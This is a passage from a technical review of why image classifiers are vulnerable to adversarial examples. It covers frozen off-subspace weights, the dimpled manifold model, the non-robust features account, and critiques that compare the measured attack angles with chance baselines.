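$$u_i\,x \ \text{ if neuron } i \text{ is active } (w_i\cdot x>0), \qquad 0 \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

For each training example, the gradient of the loss with respect to a first-layer unit's weight vector w_i is a multiple of the input x. If every training input lies in a linear subspace P, every update to w_i lies in P too, and the component of w_i at right angles to P keeps its random starting value. The simplest example is a pixel that is black in all training images. Its weights are always multiplied by zero, so training never changes them. They have no effect on the network's output until someone brightens the pixel.

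The size of the resulting gradient follows from adding up these leftovers. At an input x₀ in P, the part of the network's gradient that points off the subspace is the sum of u_i times the frozen component of w_i, over the active neurons. Let k be the number of active neurons (in this formula k is not the intrinsic dimension). Which neurons are active depends only on the trained components, so the frozen ones are still independent random vectors. Each of the ℓ coordinates of the sum has variance k/(md), which makes its typical length √(kℓ/(md)). Melamed and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16), the length is at least

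$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}.$$

With half the neurons active (k/m = 0.5) and 90% of directions off the data (ℓ/d = 0.9), this is √(0.45/2) ≈ 0.47, and the typical length is 0.67.

The first-order formula for boundary distance divides a score of 4.6, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.01, by 0.67 to give a perturbation of length about 7. An input with 3,072 coordinates of size around 1 has length 55, so the perturbation is 12% of the input's length, more than sixty times the share that DeepFool needed on GoogLeNet. Frozen weights in a two-layer network therefore produce a weakness, but a much smaller one than in deep networks that classify photographs. The perturbation does shrink relative to the input as the dimension d grows, because the input's length grows like √d while the score at the inputs nearest the margin grows only like a power of log d.

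### One perturbation for every input

A steep gradient at one point does not guarantee that the score ever reaches zero, so Melamed and colleagues also constructed a perturbation that changes the answer. They added up the frozen components of all neurons with negative output weights and subtracted those of all neurons with positive ones. A step in this direction raises the input to each negative neuron and lowers the input to each positive one, so the score falls. The opposite step makes it rise. The direction is the same for every input in P, apart from its sign, and only the required length depends on the input. That length is at most

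$$8\sqrt{2}\;|N(x_0)|\;\frac{m}{k'}\sqrt{\frac{d}{\ell}},$$

where k′ counts the active neurons whose output weights oppose the current answer. The factor √(d/ℓ) is the same one that applies to an attacker confined to ℓ random directions.

The proof requires the number of neurons m to be small relative to the codimension ℓ, with ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1) log(m²d). The perturbation combines the neurons' frozen components, so moving along one neuron's component also adds those of the m − 1 others, which overlap slightly with it at random. The condition keeps the sum of these overlaps smaller than the intended effect. For CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, with 90% of them off the data, it allows at most eight neurons. Melamed and colleagues describe this condition as a limitation of their proof technique. The bound on the perturbation's length is also loose at this input size. If a quarter of the neurons count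 towards k′, a score of 4.6 gives a bound about four times the length of the input. The theorem becomes informative only for much larger inputs.

### Two remedies

If leftover random weights cause the problem, making them smaller should reduce it. Melamed and colleagues proved that when the initial weights have standard deviation β, the off-subspace gradient is at most β√(2kℓ/m). Reducing β from the usual 1/√d to 1/(d√2) brings this gradient below 1/√d, so a perturbation has to be about as long as the input to change the predicted class.

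The other remedy is weight decay, here L2 regularisation, which adds λ/2 times the sum of squared weights to the loss. With step size η, every step multiplies the frozen components by 1 − ηλ, and no training point's gradient counteracts the shrinkage. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.001, shrinking them by a factor of 78 takes about 44,000 steps and gives the same guarantee for a CIFAR-sized input.

Melamed and colleagues tried both remedies on 7 points along a line in the plane and on 25 points in a plane in three-dimensional space. In each case the boundary moved away from the data in the perpendicular direction. They then trained three-layer networks on points from a 28-dimensional sphere in 784 dimensions, and on MNIST digits reduced to their 32 directions of greatest variance. Smaller starting weights in the first layer made PGD perturbations longer both when the attack had to leave the subspace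 and when it was unrestricted, but perturbations within the subspace stayed almost the same length. This is good evidence for the mechanism, though the experimenters had first removed the digits' components outside the subspace.

### Longer training and deeper networks

Haldar and colleagues object that the effect disappears if training goes on long enough. When both layers train on the logistic loss and the loss becomes small enough, the weights keep growing, and their overall direction approaches a combination of the training inputs, which has no component off the subspace. The weights' components off the subspace stay fixed while the rest grow, so their share tends to zero. Haldar and colleagues accept that real training stops before this point, but deny that starting weights are the main cause of off-manifold vulnerability.

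Their own theorem assumes that the data form clusters on parallel flats, each with a small random offset from the others. Under further conditions, including nearly perpendicular cluster means, a fully converged two-layer network is accurate but still has adversarial perturbations along the offsets. As codimension grows, the bound on the largest change to any coordinate goes to zero, but the Euclidean bound levels off at a constant. Training in this model sets the off-manifold weights to fit accidental differences between clusters rather than leaving them unconstrained, which is closer to Tanay and Griffin's overfitting. In simulations of the model, smaller starting weights and weight decay helped only slightly.

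The frozen-weights argument extends beyond two-layer networks with a fixed output layer. In a fully connected network of any depth, the gradient for a first-layer neuron's weights is still a multiple of the input, so their off-subspace component stays frozen even if every layer trains. The argument is harder to apply to convolutional networks. Their first layer applies small filters, often of 3 × 3 pixels, all over the image, and small patches of photographs vary in every direction that such a filter can detect, so no component of the filter is frozen. The argument also depends on plain gradient descent, because optimisers such as Adam rescale each coordinate separately and can change the off-subspace component.

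Two papers give partial results for deeper networks, both limited to linear ones, which have no nonlinear step between layers. *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks* (2023) proves that learning happens only within a small subspace, and that weight decay shrinks the remaining weights towards zero. *Solving Inverse Problems with Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, with weight decay, greater depth reduces the error off the data subspace. Stronger decay reduces this error faster but worsens the fit to the data.

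*Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (Belrose and Scherlis, 2024) measured how a small change to a nonlinear network's starting weights affects its trained weights. Along a large set of directions in weight space, training left the change almost intact. Changes along these directions had virtually no effect on outputs for ordinary data, but did affect outputs for inputs far from the data. These directions resemble frozen weights, although adversarial examples are usually very close to real data.

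Other theorems concern untrained networks. According to *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), earlier work proved that random fully connected ReLU networks of constant depth change their answer under perturbations of roughly the input's length divided by √d. A 2025 proof showed that random convolutional networks also have adversarial examples, but with a weaker bound on the perturbation's length. These results apply to trained networks only to the extent that training leaves the initial weights unchanged.

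### Curved manifolds

A curved manifold with few dimensions can still extend in every direction of the input space. A circle is one-dimensional, but its points extend in both directions of the plane, so a network trained on them receives gradients in both. The frozen-weights argument depends on the smallest flat subspace that contains the data, which can have many more dimensions than the manifold itself. Melamed and colleagues found that capturing 95% of the variance of CIFAR-10 takes 216 flat dimensions, several times the intrinsic dimension estimated above. The remaining directions hold the other 5%, so weights in those directions still change, but slowly, as in the bird-and-insect example. Melamed and colleagues leave open the question of when a network trained on a curved manifold has small adversarial perturbations perpendicular to the tangent space.

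Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, allows curved manifolds but asks a different question: how fast does the share of vulnerable data grow as the attacker's limit rises? Suppose the limit goes from ε to ε + t. Under regularity conditions on the boundary distance, the newly vulnerable share in each suitably uniform region of the manifold grows like

$$t^{\,(k-a)/b}.$$

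Here k is the intrinsic dimension, a is the number of directions along the manifold in which the boundary distance stays constant to first order, and b is the order at which that distance rises in the other directions. In the ordinary case a is k − 1 and b is 1, so doubling a small increase t roughly doubles the newly vulnerable share. Codimension does not appear in the exponent, but it can still affect how far away the boundary is. Huang takes that distance as given instead of deriving it from training, so the open problem remains.

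### Codimension in real images

The most direct test is to add useless dimensions to real images. Haldar and colleagues put grey borders around MNIST digits, which raises the ambient dimension without changing the distance between any two images. Shorter perturbations, measured by Euclidean length, could fool networks trained on the padded digits, and the length needed levelled off as the border widened, as the researchers' theorem predicts. Haldar and colleagues also trained networks to tell dogs from churches at 64, 128 and 320 pixels across. Accuracy was about 99% and the estimated intrinsic dimension was nearly constant, but vulnerability to perturbations within a fixed per-pixel limit increased with resolution. This second test is less well controlled because a filter of fixed size covers a smaller part of the scene at higher resolution.

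*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports the same trend across many network designs, including some built for robustness. It also reports that real networks and data violate key assumptions of the existing high-dimensional theories, so the trend alone does not confirm any of those theories.

Removing dimensions has been less successful than adding them. In their later paper on slow learning, Haldar and colleagues cite experiments in which projecting images onto their high-variance directions before classification did not make networks much more robust. It should have if unconstrained directions were the main cause of adversarial examples, because the projection removes any changes in the other directions. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) adds that codimension cannot be the full explanation, because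 researchers have also found adversarial examples on the data manifold.

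## The dimpled manifold model

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, argued that training actively pulls the decision boundary close to the images. If training merely left the off-manifold directions unconstrained, the boundary would come close only by accident. In their model, the decision boundary of a trained network runs almost parallel to the data manifold and very close to it, apart from shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side.

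Suppose that the sheet of cat and dog photographs lies flat halfway up the room, with patches of cats and dogs alternating like the squares of a chessboard. In the dimpled manifold model, the boundary is a nearly horizontal surface that dips just below the sheet under each patch of cats and rises just above it over each patch of dogs, rather than the vertical walls one might expect along the edges of the patches. The network labels everything above this surface "cat" and everything below it "dog", so moving any cat photograph a short distance straight down changes its label to "dog".

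### Two phases of training

In a 2022 revision of the paper, Shamir and colleagues divided training into a fast clinging phase and a slower dimpling phase. The network starts with random weights, so its boundary starts in a random position. Suppose the boundary passes well above the sheet in some region, so that the network labels every photograph there "dog". Correcting the misclassified cats moves the boundary down. Where the boundary passes below the sheet, correcting misclassified dogs moves it up. Both kinds of correction therefore move the boundary towards the sheet. Shamir and colleagues compare the boundary to a thin piece of metal bent into shape by many small hammer blows.

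Once the decision boundary is close to the image manifold, further training forms the dimples. The clinging depends on where the training images lie, while the dimpling depends on how they are labelled.

The 2021 version adds an argument for why training would settle on this shape. Passing a cluster of cats on one side restricts how a vertical wall can pass the clusters farther along, so many compromises are about equally good. A horizontal surface can go under one cluster and over the next without conflict. Networks with different designs and starting weights could therefore end up with similar boundaries near the data, even if they differ elsewhere.

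### Steep gradients and shallow dimples

The model also predicts that a network's scores change steeply at right angles to the manifold. A simplified formula shows what the network gains from this. Let u be a photograph's position on the sheet, z the height above the sheet, and h(u) the height of the boundary. If the cat score's lead over the dog score rises at a constant rate s with height, then

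$$F(u,z) = s\,\bigl(z - h(u)\bigr).$$

A photograph on the sheet has z = 0, so its lead is −s h(u). The dimples must be at least m/s deep to give every training photograph a lead of at least m for the correct class.

Suppose a cat photograph and a dog photograph are a distance of 1 apart on the sheet, and each needs a lead of 5. Within that distance, the boundary has to climb from 5 below the sheet to 5 above it if s = 1, but only from 0.25 below to 0.25 above if s = 20. Shamir and colleagues argue that the gentler surface is simpler and therefore easier to learn. Its dimples can also be wide enough to cover several training photographs and the space between them, which may help the network classify new photographs. A network can have steep gradients because it adds up a huge number of inputs, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument.

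This is an intuitive argument rather than a proof. Whatever the value of s, the lead still has to change from 5 to −5 along the sheet between the two photographs, so the steep gradient simplifies only the shape of the boundary. Melamed and colleagues later proved that the perpendicular gradient is large for data on a flat subspace, but their proof relies on parts of the initial weights that training leaves unchanged, rather than on training bending the boundary.

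### Clinging and dimpling in trained networks

Shamir and colleagues first looked for the two phases in two and three dimensions, where they could see the whole boundary. They trained two-layer networks with 4,000 hidden neurons on points along a diagonal line in the two-dimensional case and on points in a plane in the three-dimensional case. In both cases, the boundary moved very close to the data within a few epochs (passes through the training set) and then slowly formed dimples that fitted the labels. At the end of training, the gradients at the data points were almost perpendicular to the line or plane.

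For photographs, they trained a network on CIFAR-10 with the ten classes merged into two, even-numbered and odd-numbered. After each epoch, they measured the average boundary distance of 100 random images by following an attack until the label changed. The distance fell during the first epochs and then stayed roughly constant. This fits the two phases, since shallow dimples should hardly affect the average. However, the curve doesn't show direction, so a boundary that approached the images from any side could produce it.

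The 2021 version also describes a high-dimensional test in which the manifold is known exactly. Shamir and colleagues generated artificial images, each with 3,072 pixel values computed from 128 random numbers, and used a linear rule on those numbers to divide the images into two classes. They compared the length of a single attack step with the length of its on-manifold part. For a random direction, the ratio would be √(3,072/128), or about 4.9.

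| How the 128 numbers determine the image | Network accuracy | Step length ÷ length of on-manifold part |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97% | 1.0001 |
| Trigonometric functions | 94% | 33 |
| Polynomials | 93% | 18 |

The two curved cases are the best evidence that a boundary can align with the manifold far more closely than chance would predict. In the linear case, the attack stayed almost entirely within the manifold. Shamir and colleagues had expected this, because a flat boundary at right angles to the manifold already separates the classes, so dimples would not improve the classification. Whether the model predicts that the boundary will cling to the manifold therefore depends on the task as well as the codimension.

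Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, had found a similar dependence on the labels. He trained a ResNet-18 to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, with pixel values around −1 and 1, and with 10% of the training images mislabeled. After one epoch the network was robust. By the time it fitted 99.9% of the training labels, changing each pixel by 0.01 made it misclassify almost every test image, although a linear classifier for the same task can withstand changes of 0.9. Without the wrong labels, the network did not become vulnerable. The boundary came close to the images only when the network had to separate interleaved training points, which fits the idea of dimples but also Tanay and Griffin's overfitting explanation.

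### Size, appearance and accuracy

A boundary with this shape would explain several properties of adversarial examples. They exist because a large region that the network labels "dog" begins just below the cat images, even though nothing in it looks like a dog. They are close to the original images because the dimples are shallow. Since the boundary runs roughly parallel to the manifold, the distance to it should also be similar for most images, and Shamir and colleagues report that it is.

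The perturbations do not resemble the target class because they are nearly perpendicular to the direction toward images of that class. If the nearest dog image is in the direction (1, 0, …, 0), a random unit vector perpendicular to it has a first coordinate of zero and other coordinates with magnitudes around 1/√n. A short perturbation in such a direction changes all the pixels slightly and looks like faint noise.

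Adversarial perturbations look noisy partly because of how attackers measure their size, according to an appendix to the paper. An attack with a per-pixel limit usually changes every pixel by the same amount, whether or not it matters much to the network. A Euclidean attack changes each pixel in proportion to its gradient. The changes are largest on the object and around its edges, so they often form an object-shaped halo.

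The model also links robustness to lower accuracy. A steep gradient perpendicular to the image manifold makes it easier for training to move the boundary around fixed images, and for an attack to move an image across a fixed boundary. Any method that limits the gradient in all directions forces the boundary to bend more sharply around the training images, which makes the network harder to train and tends to reduce its accuracy.

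Shamir and colleagues suggest that people are immune to these perturbations because human vision has adapted to natural images and in effect projects every image onto the manifold of natural images, discarding the off-manifold part. They consider projection a promising defence for networks too, but note that nobody can yet describe the manifold precisely enough. Haldar and colleagues cite experiments in which removing low-variance directions added little robustness, so a crude projection is not enough.

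### Why adversarial training would deepen the dimples

Suppose an attack moves each training image 2ε off the manifold, ε to reach the boundary and another ε to produce a confident wrong answer. Adversarial training gives the moved images their correct labels, so the dimples must deepen by about 2ε. The clinging phase hardly changes, because the moved images are still very close to the manifold. Deeper dimples take more training and require sharper turns, and the boundary may miss small clusters, which would explain the lower accuracy on unaltered images. Shamir and colleagues show the deepening in a three-dimensional toy problem, using two networks with the same design and starting weights.

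The shortest way out of a deep dimple runs partly towards its side, where the other class lies, instead of straight down. Perturbations against adversarially trained networks should therefore have a larger on-manifold part and look more like the target class. This agrees with Kim and colleagues' finding that such perturbations stay closer to an estimated manifold. In Srinivas and colleagues' experiments, sensitivity fell first off the manifold and only later along it. This order also agrees with the model, because the formula for F gives deeper dimples when the perpendicular gradient is less steep.

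### Attacks on and off an estimated manifold

To test the model on real images, Shamir and colleagues estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images. They slightly changed each of the k numbers in an image's compressed form and recorded how the reconstruction changed. The k resulting directions span a flat approximation of the manifold near the image. For CIFAR-10, they trained the autoencoder only on planes and cars, and for ImageNet, only on goldfish and white sharks.

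In one experiment, Shamir and colleagues found a perturbation with ordinary PGD, projected it onto the estimated manifold, and added only the projection to the image. They then measured how much of the original change in the scores it produced. In another experiment, they restricted every step of the attack to directions either on or off the manifold and compared the perturbation lengths needed to change the label. The table also lists the values that a flat boundary unrelated to the manifold would give: k/n for the share of the effect, and √(n/k) for the on-manifold distance.

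| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambient dimension n | 784 | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Dimension of the estimated manifold k | 16 | 128 | 3,584 |
| On-manifold share of the attack's effect | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| The same share by chance | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| Length of unrestricted attack | 1.01 | 0.30 | 0.149 |
| Length of off-manifold attack | 1.05 (103%) | 0.305 (101%) | 0.152 (102%) |
| Length of on-manifold attack | 3.68 (364%) | 1.87 (623%) | 0.849 (570%) |
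| Length of on-manifold attack by chance | 700% | 490% | 648% |

Attacks that cannot move along the estimated manifold need perturbations almost as short as those of unrestricted attacks, while attacks that must stay on it need perturbations about four to six times as long. However, chance alone would produce most of this difference, and only the on-manifold distance for CIFAR-10 clearly exceeds the chance value. On MNIST, the attacks lie closer to the manifold than random directions would. Shamir and colleagues suggest that this is because a linear classifier can already separate the digits well, as in their linear artificial images. The estimate of the manifold is also rough. On average, a CIFAR-10 reconstruction lies a distance of 7.9 from its original, which is 26 times the length of the unrestricted attack.

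The two kinds of perturbation also look different. The on-manifold attack turned a 7 into a 9 by drawing a loop at the top, and a plane into a bird by reshaping the wings and colouring the head. The off-manifold attacks added cloudy noise around the object. This agrees with the idea that on-manifold perturbations need real features of the target class. But an autoencoder can produce only image-like changes, so an attack restricted to its directions would probably look meaningful whatever the shape of the boundary.

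### Learning from images with wrong labels

Shamir and colleagues also applied their model to an experiment by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network, chose a target class for each training image, and perturbed the image slightly so that the network assigned it to that class. They then labelled each image with its target class, so nearly all of the labels would look wrong to a person. Finally, they trained a new network on the relabelled images alone and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels.

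One version used random target classes. In the other, the original class determined the target, so that, for example, every bird became a "cat" and every cat a "deer". Accuracy on unaltered test images was far above chance in both versions.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
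| Perturbed images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The version with fixed targets is stronger evidence. Every image labelled "cat" shows a bird, so a network that relied on visible shapes would call real birds cats and get almost every test image wrong. With random targets, an attack may slightly strengthen visible features of the target class, and a network could learn from those. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a linear classifier on ten features that small perturbations cannot reverse. Its accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images was 23.5% after training on the random-target set, but only 6.8%, below the 10% expected from guessing, after training on the fixed-target set.

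Ilyas and colleagues explain the result by features that are predictive but not robust. For two classes with labels y = 1 and y = −1, they define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is useful if y f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if this remains true after an attacker has chosen the worst allowed perturbation of every image:

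$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\right] > 0.$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. Suppose that, before any scaling, one measurement averages 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1, and a faint pixel pattern averages 0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The measurement alone classifies 84% of the images correctly, and the pattern alone over 99.9%. An accurate classifier will rely mostly on the pattern, although a change of little more than 0.1 flips the pattern's sign in a typical image. In Tanay and Griffin's terms, this would be type 1, a tilt that improves accuracy.

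On this reading, a perturbation that turns a bird into a "cat" adds faint patterns that real cats also have. The new network learns to associate these patterns with the label "cat" and then detects them in real photographs of cats.

The dimpled manifold explanation does not require such patterns. In the cat and dog example, with the "cat" side above the boundary, the original network's boundary runs a distance ε below each cat image and ε above each dog image. The attack moves each image 2ε, to the other side of the boundary. The new network then places its boundary ε above each moved image labeled "dog" and ε below each one labeled "cat".

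| Photograph | Original height | Original network's boundary | Height after attack | New label | New network's boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | −ε | −2ε | dog | −ε |
| Dog | 0 | +ε | +2ε | cat | +ε |

Both networks end up with the same boundary, so the new network labels unaltered cats and dogs correctly. But if the new dimples were more than 2ε deep, the new boundary would pass on the wrong side of the unaltered photographs.

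Shamir and colleagues call this a simpler explanation and say it does not necessarily contradict the original one. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, the perturbations that the new network learns from contain information about real cats and dogs, whereas under the dimpled manifold model they only need to contain information about where the original network put its boundary.

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can recover another network's decision boundary from that network's errors alone. Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 for two epochs and kept only the 18,768 training images it misclassified, unaltered and labelled with its wrong answers. A new network trained on these images reached 49.7% accuracy on the test set. Wallace considers this a form of distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another. He also gave random labels to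 32 random points in the plane, trained a small network on them, and then trained a second network on adversarial examples made against the first. The second network labelled 23 of the original points correctly. Because the labels were random, it could have learned them only through the first network's boundary.

In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied that distillation supports their reading. They argued that the relabelling experiment must pass on features rather than weights, because it works even when the new network has a different design, and that these features must be useful, because the new network classifies real images well.

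They also pointed to another of Nakkiran's experiments, in which he built perturbations that fooled one CIFAR-10 network but not ten others. These perturbations rarely fooled newly trained networks either, succeeding 1.7% of the time, compared with 82.5% for ordinary PGD perturbations. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with fixed targets, networks trained on PGD perturbations classified 33.2% of unaltered images correctly. Networks trained on his perturbations classified only 2.8% correctly and gave 70.8% the shifted label, as one would expect if they had learned from the visible shapes.

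Nakkiran's result is a problem for the simple dimpled picture because his perturbations also cross the original network's boundary but do not lead a new network to the same boundary. Real images have thousands of off-manifold directions rather than a single vertical one, and different networks apparently share only some of their vulnerable directions. The 2021 version of the dimpled manifold paper lists the transfer of adversarial examples between networks as the main remaining mystery. Shamir and colleagues hoped that the common shape of the manifold would help explain it. A common manifold could explain why every network's boundary is close to the images, but it does not determine which perpendicular directions the networks will share.

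## Objections to the dimpled manifold model, and replies

Yannic Kilcher, who reviews machine-learning papers on YouTube, published a 74-minute critique of the dimpled manifold model in June 2021, the month the paper appeared. In the video's description, he warns viewers that he disagrees with the paper and links to his replication code (Kilcher, 2021). In the video, he presents a rival account that he calls the stretchy feature model. He quotes the 2021 abstract, which does not mention the clinging and dimpling phases of training that a later abstract describes. Shamir and colleagues do not seem to have answered him in print.

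### Features that lie off the manifold

Kilcher gave his own view of adversarial examples in an interview for Super Data Science Podcast's *OpenAssistant* (2023), without referring to the dimpled manifold. He largely agreed with Ilyas and colleagues that attacks use real patterns in the data that help predict the class but are too fine for people to see. In his example, an attacker adds the fine texture of fox fur to a picture of an aeroplane. He also said that an attack moves an image in a direction that the training data never covered.

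A perturbation can add a real feature and still move an image off the data manifold. Fur texture is a real feature of foxes, but no photograph of an aeroplane has it, so adding it moves the aeroplane off the manifold. Both the feature view and the dimpled manifold model therefore predict off-manifold perturbations, and measuring a perturbation's angle to the manifold cannot decide between them. They differ on whether the perturbation contains information about real foxes. In Nakkiran's experiment, a new network learned almost nothing about real classes from perturbations that had fooled only one network. This result favours the feature view for perturbations that transfer between networks.

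Shamir and colleagues object in turn that the feature view does not explain why some features are more robust than others. Kilcher's example suggests that this is partly because a small change to every pixel can imitate a fine texture but not a large shape.

In another segment of his video, Kilcher asks whether the paper has refuted a claim by Goodfellow. Shamir and colleagues had cited one of Goodfellow's lectures for the "old mental image", in which an attack moves an image towards the centre of the nearest training images of another class. By 2021 there were other alternatives to the dimpled manifold model. Tanay and Griffin had described boundaries almost parallel to the data, and Khoury and Hadfield-Menell had analysed perturbations at right angles to it. The 2021 version of the paper cites neither, although Melamed and colleagues later cited both. The model's distinctive claim is that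 training pulls the boundary towards the data, and short off-manifold perturbations are not enough to establish that.

### Resistance to random noise

Sutton and colleagues object that neither the dimpled manifold model nor its older rivals rigorously explain why networks withstand random noise much larger than a successful attack. In their typical two-class CIFAR-10 problem, 90% of test images were vulnerable to an attack. When random noise was up to twice as large as the attack, at least one of 2,000 perturbations changed the label for 0.2% of these vulnerable images. This share rose to 2.6% at five times the size of the attack and 41% at ten times. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, it was only 2.5% at ten times.

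The model is consistent with most of this resistance, because random noise runs mostly parallel to a nearly flat boundary. If a CIFAR-10 image is 0.3 from the boundary, noise of length 3 typically moves it only about 0.05 towards or away from the boundary, and about 0.6 along a 128-dimensional manifold. On-manifold attacks needed an average length of 1.87, so the noise should usually leave the image inside its dimple.

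The 41% is harder to explain, because a perfectly flat boundary would give only about 3 images in 100,000. A rigorous explanation would need the width of the dimples in thousands of directions, which the model does not include.

### Comparing the attacks with chance

The main evidence for the model from photographs is the angle between adversarial perturbations and the estimated manifold. Shamir and colleagues measured this by dividing the length of each perturbation by the length of its on-manifold part. They acknowledged that most vectors are almost perpendicular to a low-dimensional manifold "by definition", and gave √(n/k) as the ratio for a random direction, where n is the dimension of the image space and k is the dimension of the manifold. By their own criterion, only a ratio above √(n/k) shows that the network is more sensitive to off-manifold directions.

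The table compares their averages with this baseline. The angles are approximate and derived from the ratios. The last three rows compare the lengths of on-manifold attacks with the same baseline.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation length ÷ on-manifold part | 3.68 | 5.59 | 5.5 |
| The same for a random direction | 7 | 4.89 | 6.48 |
| Angle between perturbation and manifold | 74° | 80° | 80° |
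| The same for a random direction | 82° | 78° | 81° |
| On-manifold attack ÷ unrestricted attack | 3.64 | 6.23 | 5.70 |
| The same by chance | 7 | 4.89 | 6.48 |
| Measured ÷ chance | 0.52 | 1.27 | 0.88 |

CIFAR-10 is the only dataset on which the attacks lie further from the manifold than random directions do, and the difference in angle is less than two degrees. On MNIST and ImageNet, the attacks lie closer to the manifold.

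The two sets of ratios are also not independent evidence, because they would be equal if the boundary were flat. In that case, the shortest perturbation has length d and is perpendicular to the boundary. Let s be the length of the on-manifold part of a unit vector in that direction. The perturbation's on-manifold part has length ds, so the first ratio is d/(ds) = 1/s. An attack confined to the manifold needs length d/s, so the second ratio is also 1/s. The measured pairs are similar: 3.68 and 3.64, 5.59 and 6.23, 5.5 and 5.70.

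The larger CIFAR-10 figure may partly reflect the attacks' step sizes. The paper's appendix lists steps of 0.12 for the unrestricted attack and 1.2 for the on-manifold attack. Each attack stops at the first step that changes the label, so it can overshoot the boundary by almost a full step. Subtracting half a step from each average length gives 0.24 and 1.27, a ratio of 5.3 instead of 6.2. This correction is rough, but it removes most of the excess over chance. It does not affect the 5.59 figure, which comes from an attack with steps of 0.04.

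Shamir and colleagues note that their autoencoders may have more dimensions than the true manifold, which would make the measured ratios too low. But using fewer dimensions would also raise the ratio expected by chance. If the on-manifold part of an attack is spread evenly over the estimated dimensions, removing some of them increases the measured and chance ratios by the same factor.

A better reply is that even a random perturbation would lie mostly off the manifold. About 93% of the squared length of the MNIST perturbations is off-manifold, and about 97% for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The claim that adversarial perturbations are roughly perpendicular to the estimated manifold is therefore correct, but the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet results give little reason to think that training made them so.

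The evidence for a special alignment comes mainly from the artificial images with curved manifolds. In rare cases, carefully chosen settings for these images gave ratios above 100.

### The error in the estimated manifold

A poor estimate of the manifold might explain why photographs do not show the alignment found in artificial images. If the estimated directions were unrelated to the true ones, the measured ratio would be close to chance whatever the network had learned. The autoencoders' reconstruction errors suggest this is a serious possibility.

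| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from image to reconstruction | 2.1 | 7.88 | 38.8 |
| Distance implied by the reported mean squared error | 0.15 | 0.55 | 3.9 |
| Average length of unrestricted attack | 1.01 | 0.30 | 0.149 |

The first two rows should roughly agree, since the squared distance is the mean squared error times the number of pixel values. They don't, and Shamir and colleagues do not explain why. By either measure, a typical CIFAR-10 or ImageNet photograph is farther from its reconstruction than from the decision boundary. A distance of 7.88 corresponds to an error of about 0.14 per pixel value, or 36 of 256 brightness levels.

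This makes it impossible to tell where the boundary runs relative to the true manifold at a scale of 0.3. It also affects the angles, because the manifold's directions come from the reconstruction but the attack starts from the original photograph. If the autoencoder discards fine texture, a change in texture counts as off-manifold even when real photographs vary in that way. According to the feature view, these texture patterns are what cause adversarial examples.

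In the model's defence, on-manifold attacks changed recognisable parts of the image, such as a plane's wings, so the estimated directions capture some real variation. Experiments with an exactly known manifold don't need such estimates. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, trained a network to decide whether a curve crosses itself. A program drew each curve as a 60 × 60 image from 1,200 random numbers. Changing those numbers keeps the image on the manifold, and the program can recompute the correct label after every change.

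The network was trained on 66 million images and classified 98.75% of unaltered test images correctly. The most effective on-manifold attack reduced its accuracy only to 94.8%, while a pixel attack of length 0.15 reduced it to 12.9%. Lengths measured in the 1,200 numbers can't be compared with lengths measured in pixels, but Kindermans and Staats also tried on-manifold attacks up to 64 times as large as the most effective one, and these reduced accuracy less.

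Each image depends on the positions of 100 points in the plane, so the manifold has at most 200 dimensions out of 3,600. By chance, at least 94% of the squared length of a random perturbation would therefore lie off the manifold. This explains why on-manifold attacks would need to be longer, but not why they failed at every length tried. They failed because the network's boundary follows the true one closely along the manifold, so an image that crosses the network's boundary has usually changed its correct label as well.

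This is good evidence that nearly all of the network's vulnerability lies off the manifold, and it does not depend on an autoencoder. But it does not show that the boundary stays close to the manifold, because a boundary that cuts the manifold along the right curve and then tilts, or passes close to the images off the manifold, would give the same result.

### Was the boundary already close before training?

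Shamir and colleagues found that the average distance from the images to the decision boundary falls during the first epochs of training, and they present this as evidence that the boundary clings to the image manifold. But the boundary was already close to the images when their measurements began, and a simple calculation suggests why.

Consider a ReLU network without biases, the constants that networks usually add to each neuron's input. Multiplying an image by a positive number multiplies every score by the same number, so the lead of one class over another is F(x) = ∇F(x) · x. The first-order boundary distance is then

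$$\frac{|\nabla F(x)\cdot x|}{\lVert \nabla F(x)\rVert},$$

which is the length of the image's projection onto the direction of the gradient. If that direction is unrelated to the image before training, the projection is about ‖x‖/√n long. This is the typical size of a single pixel value, or roughly 0.5 when values run from 0 to 1. The boundary of an untrained network can therefore be almost as close as the 0.3 found for a trained CIFAR-10 network.

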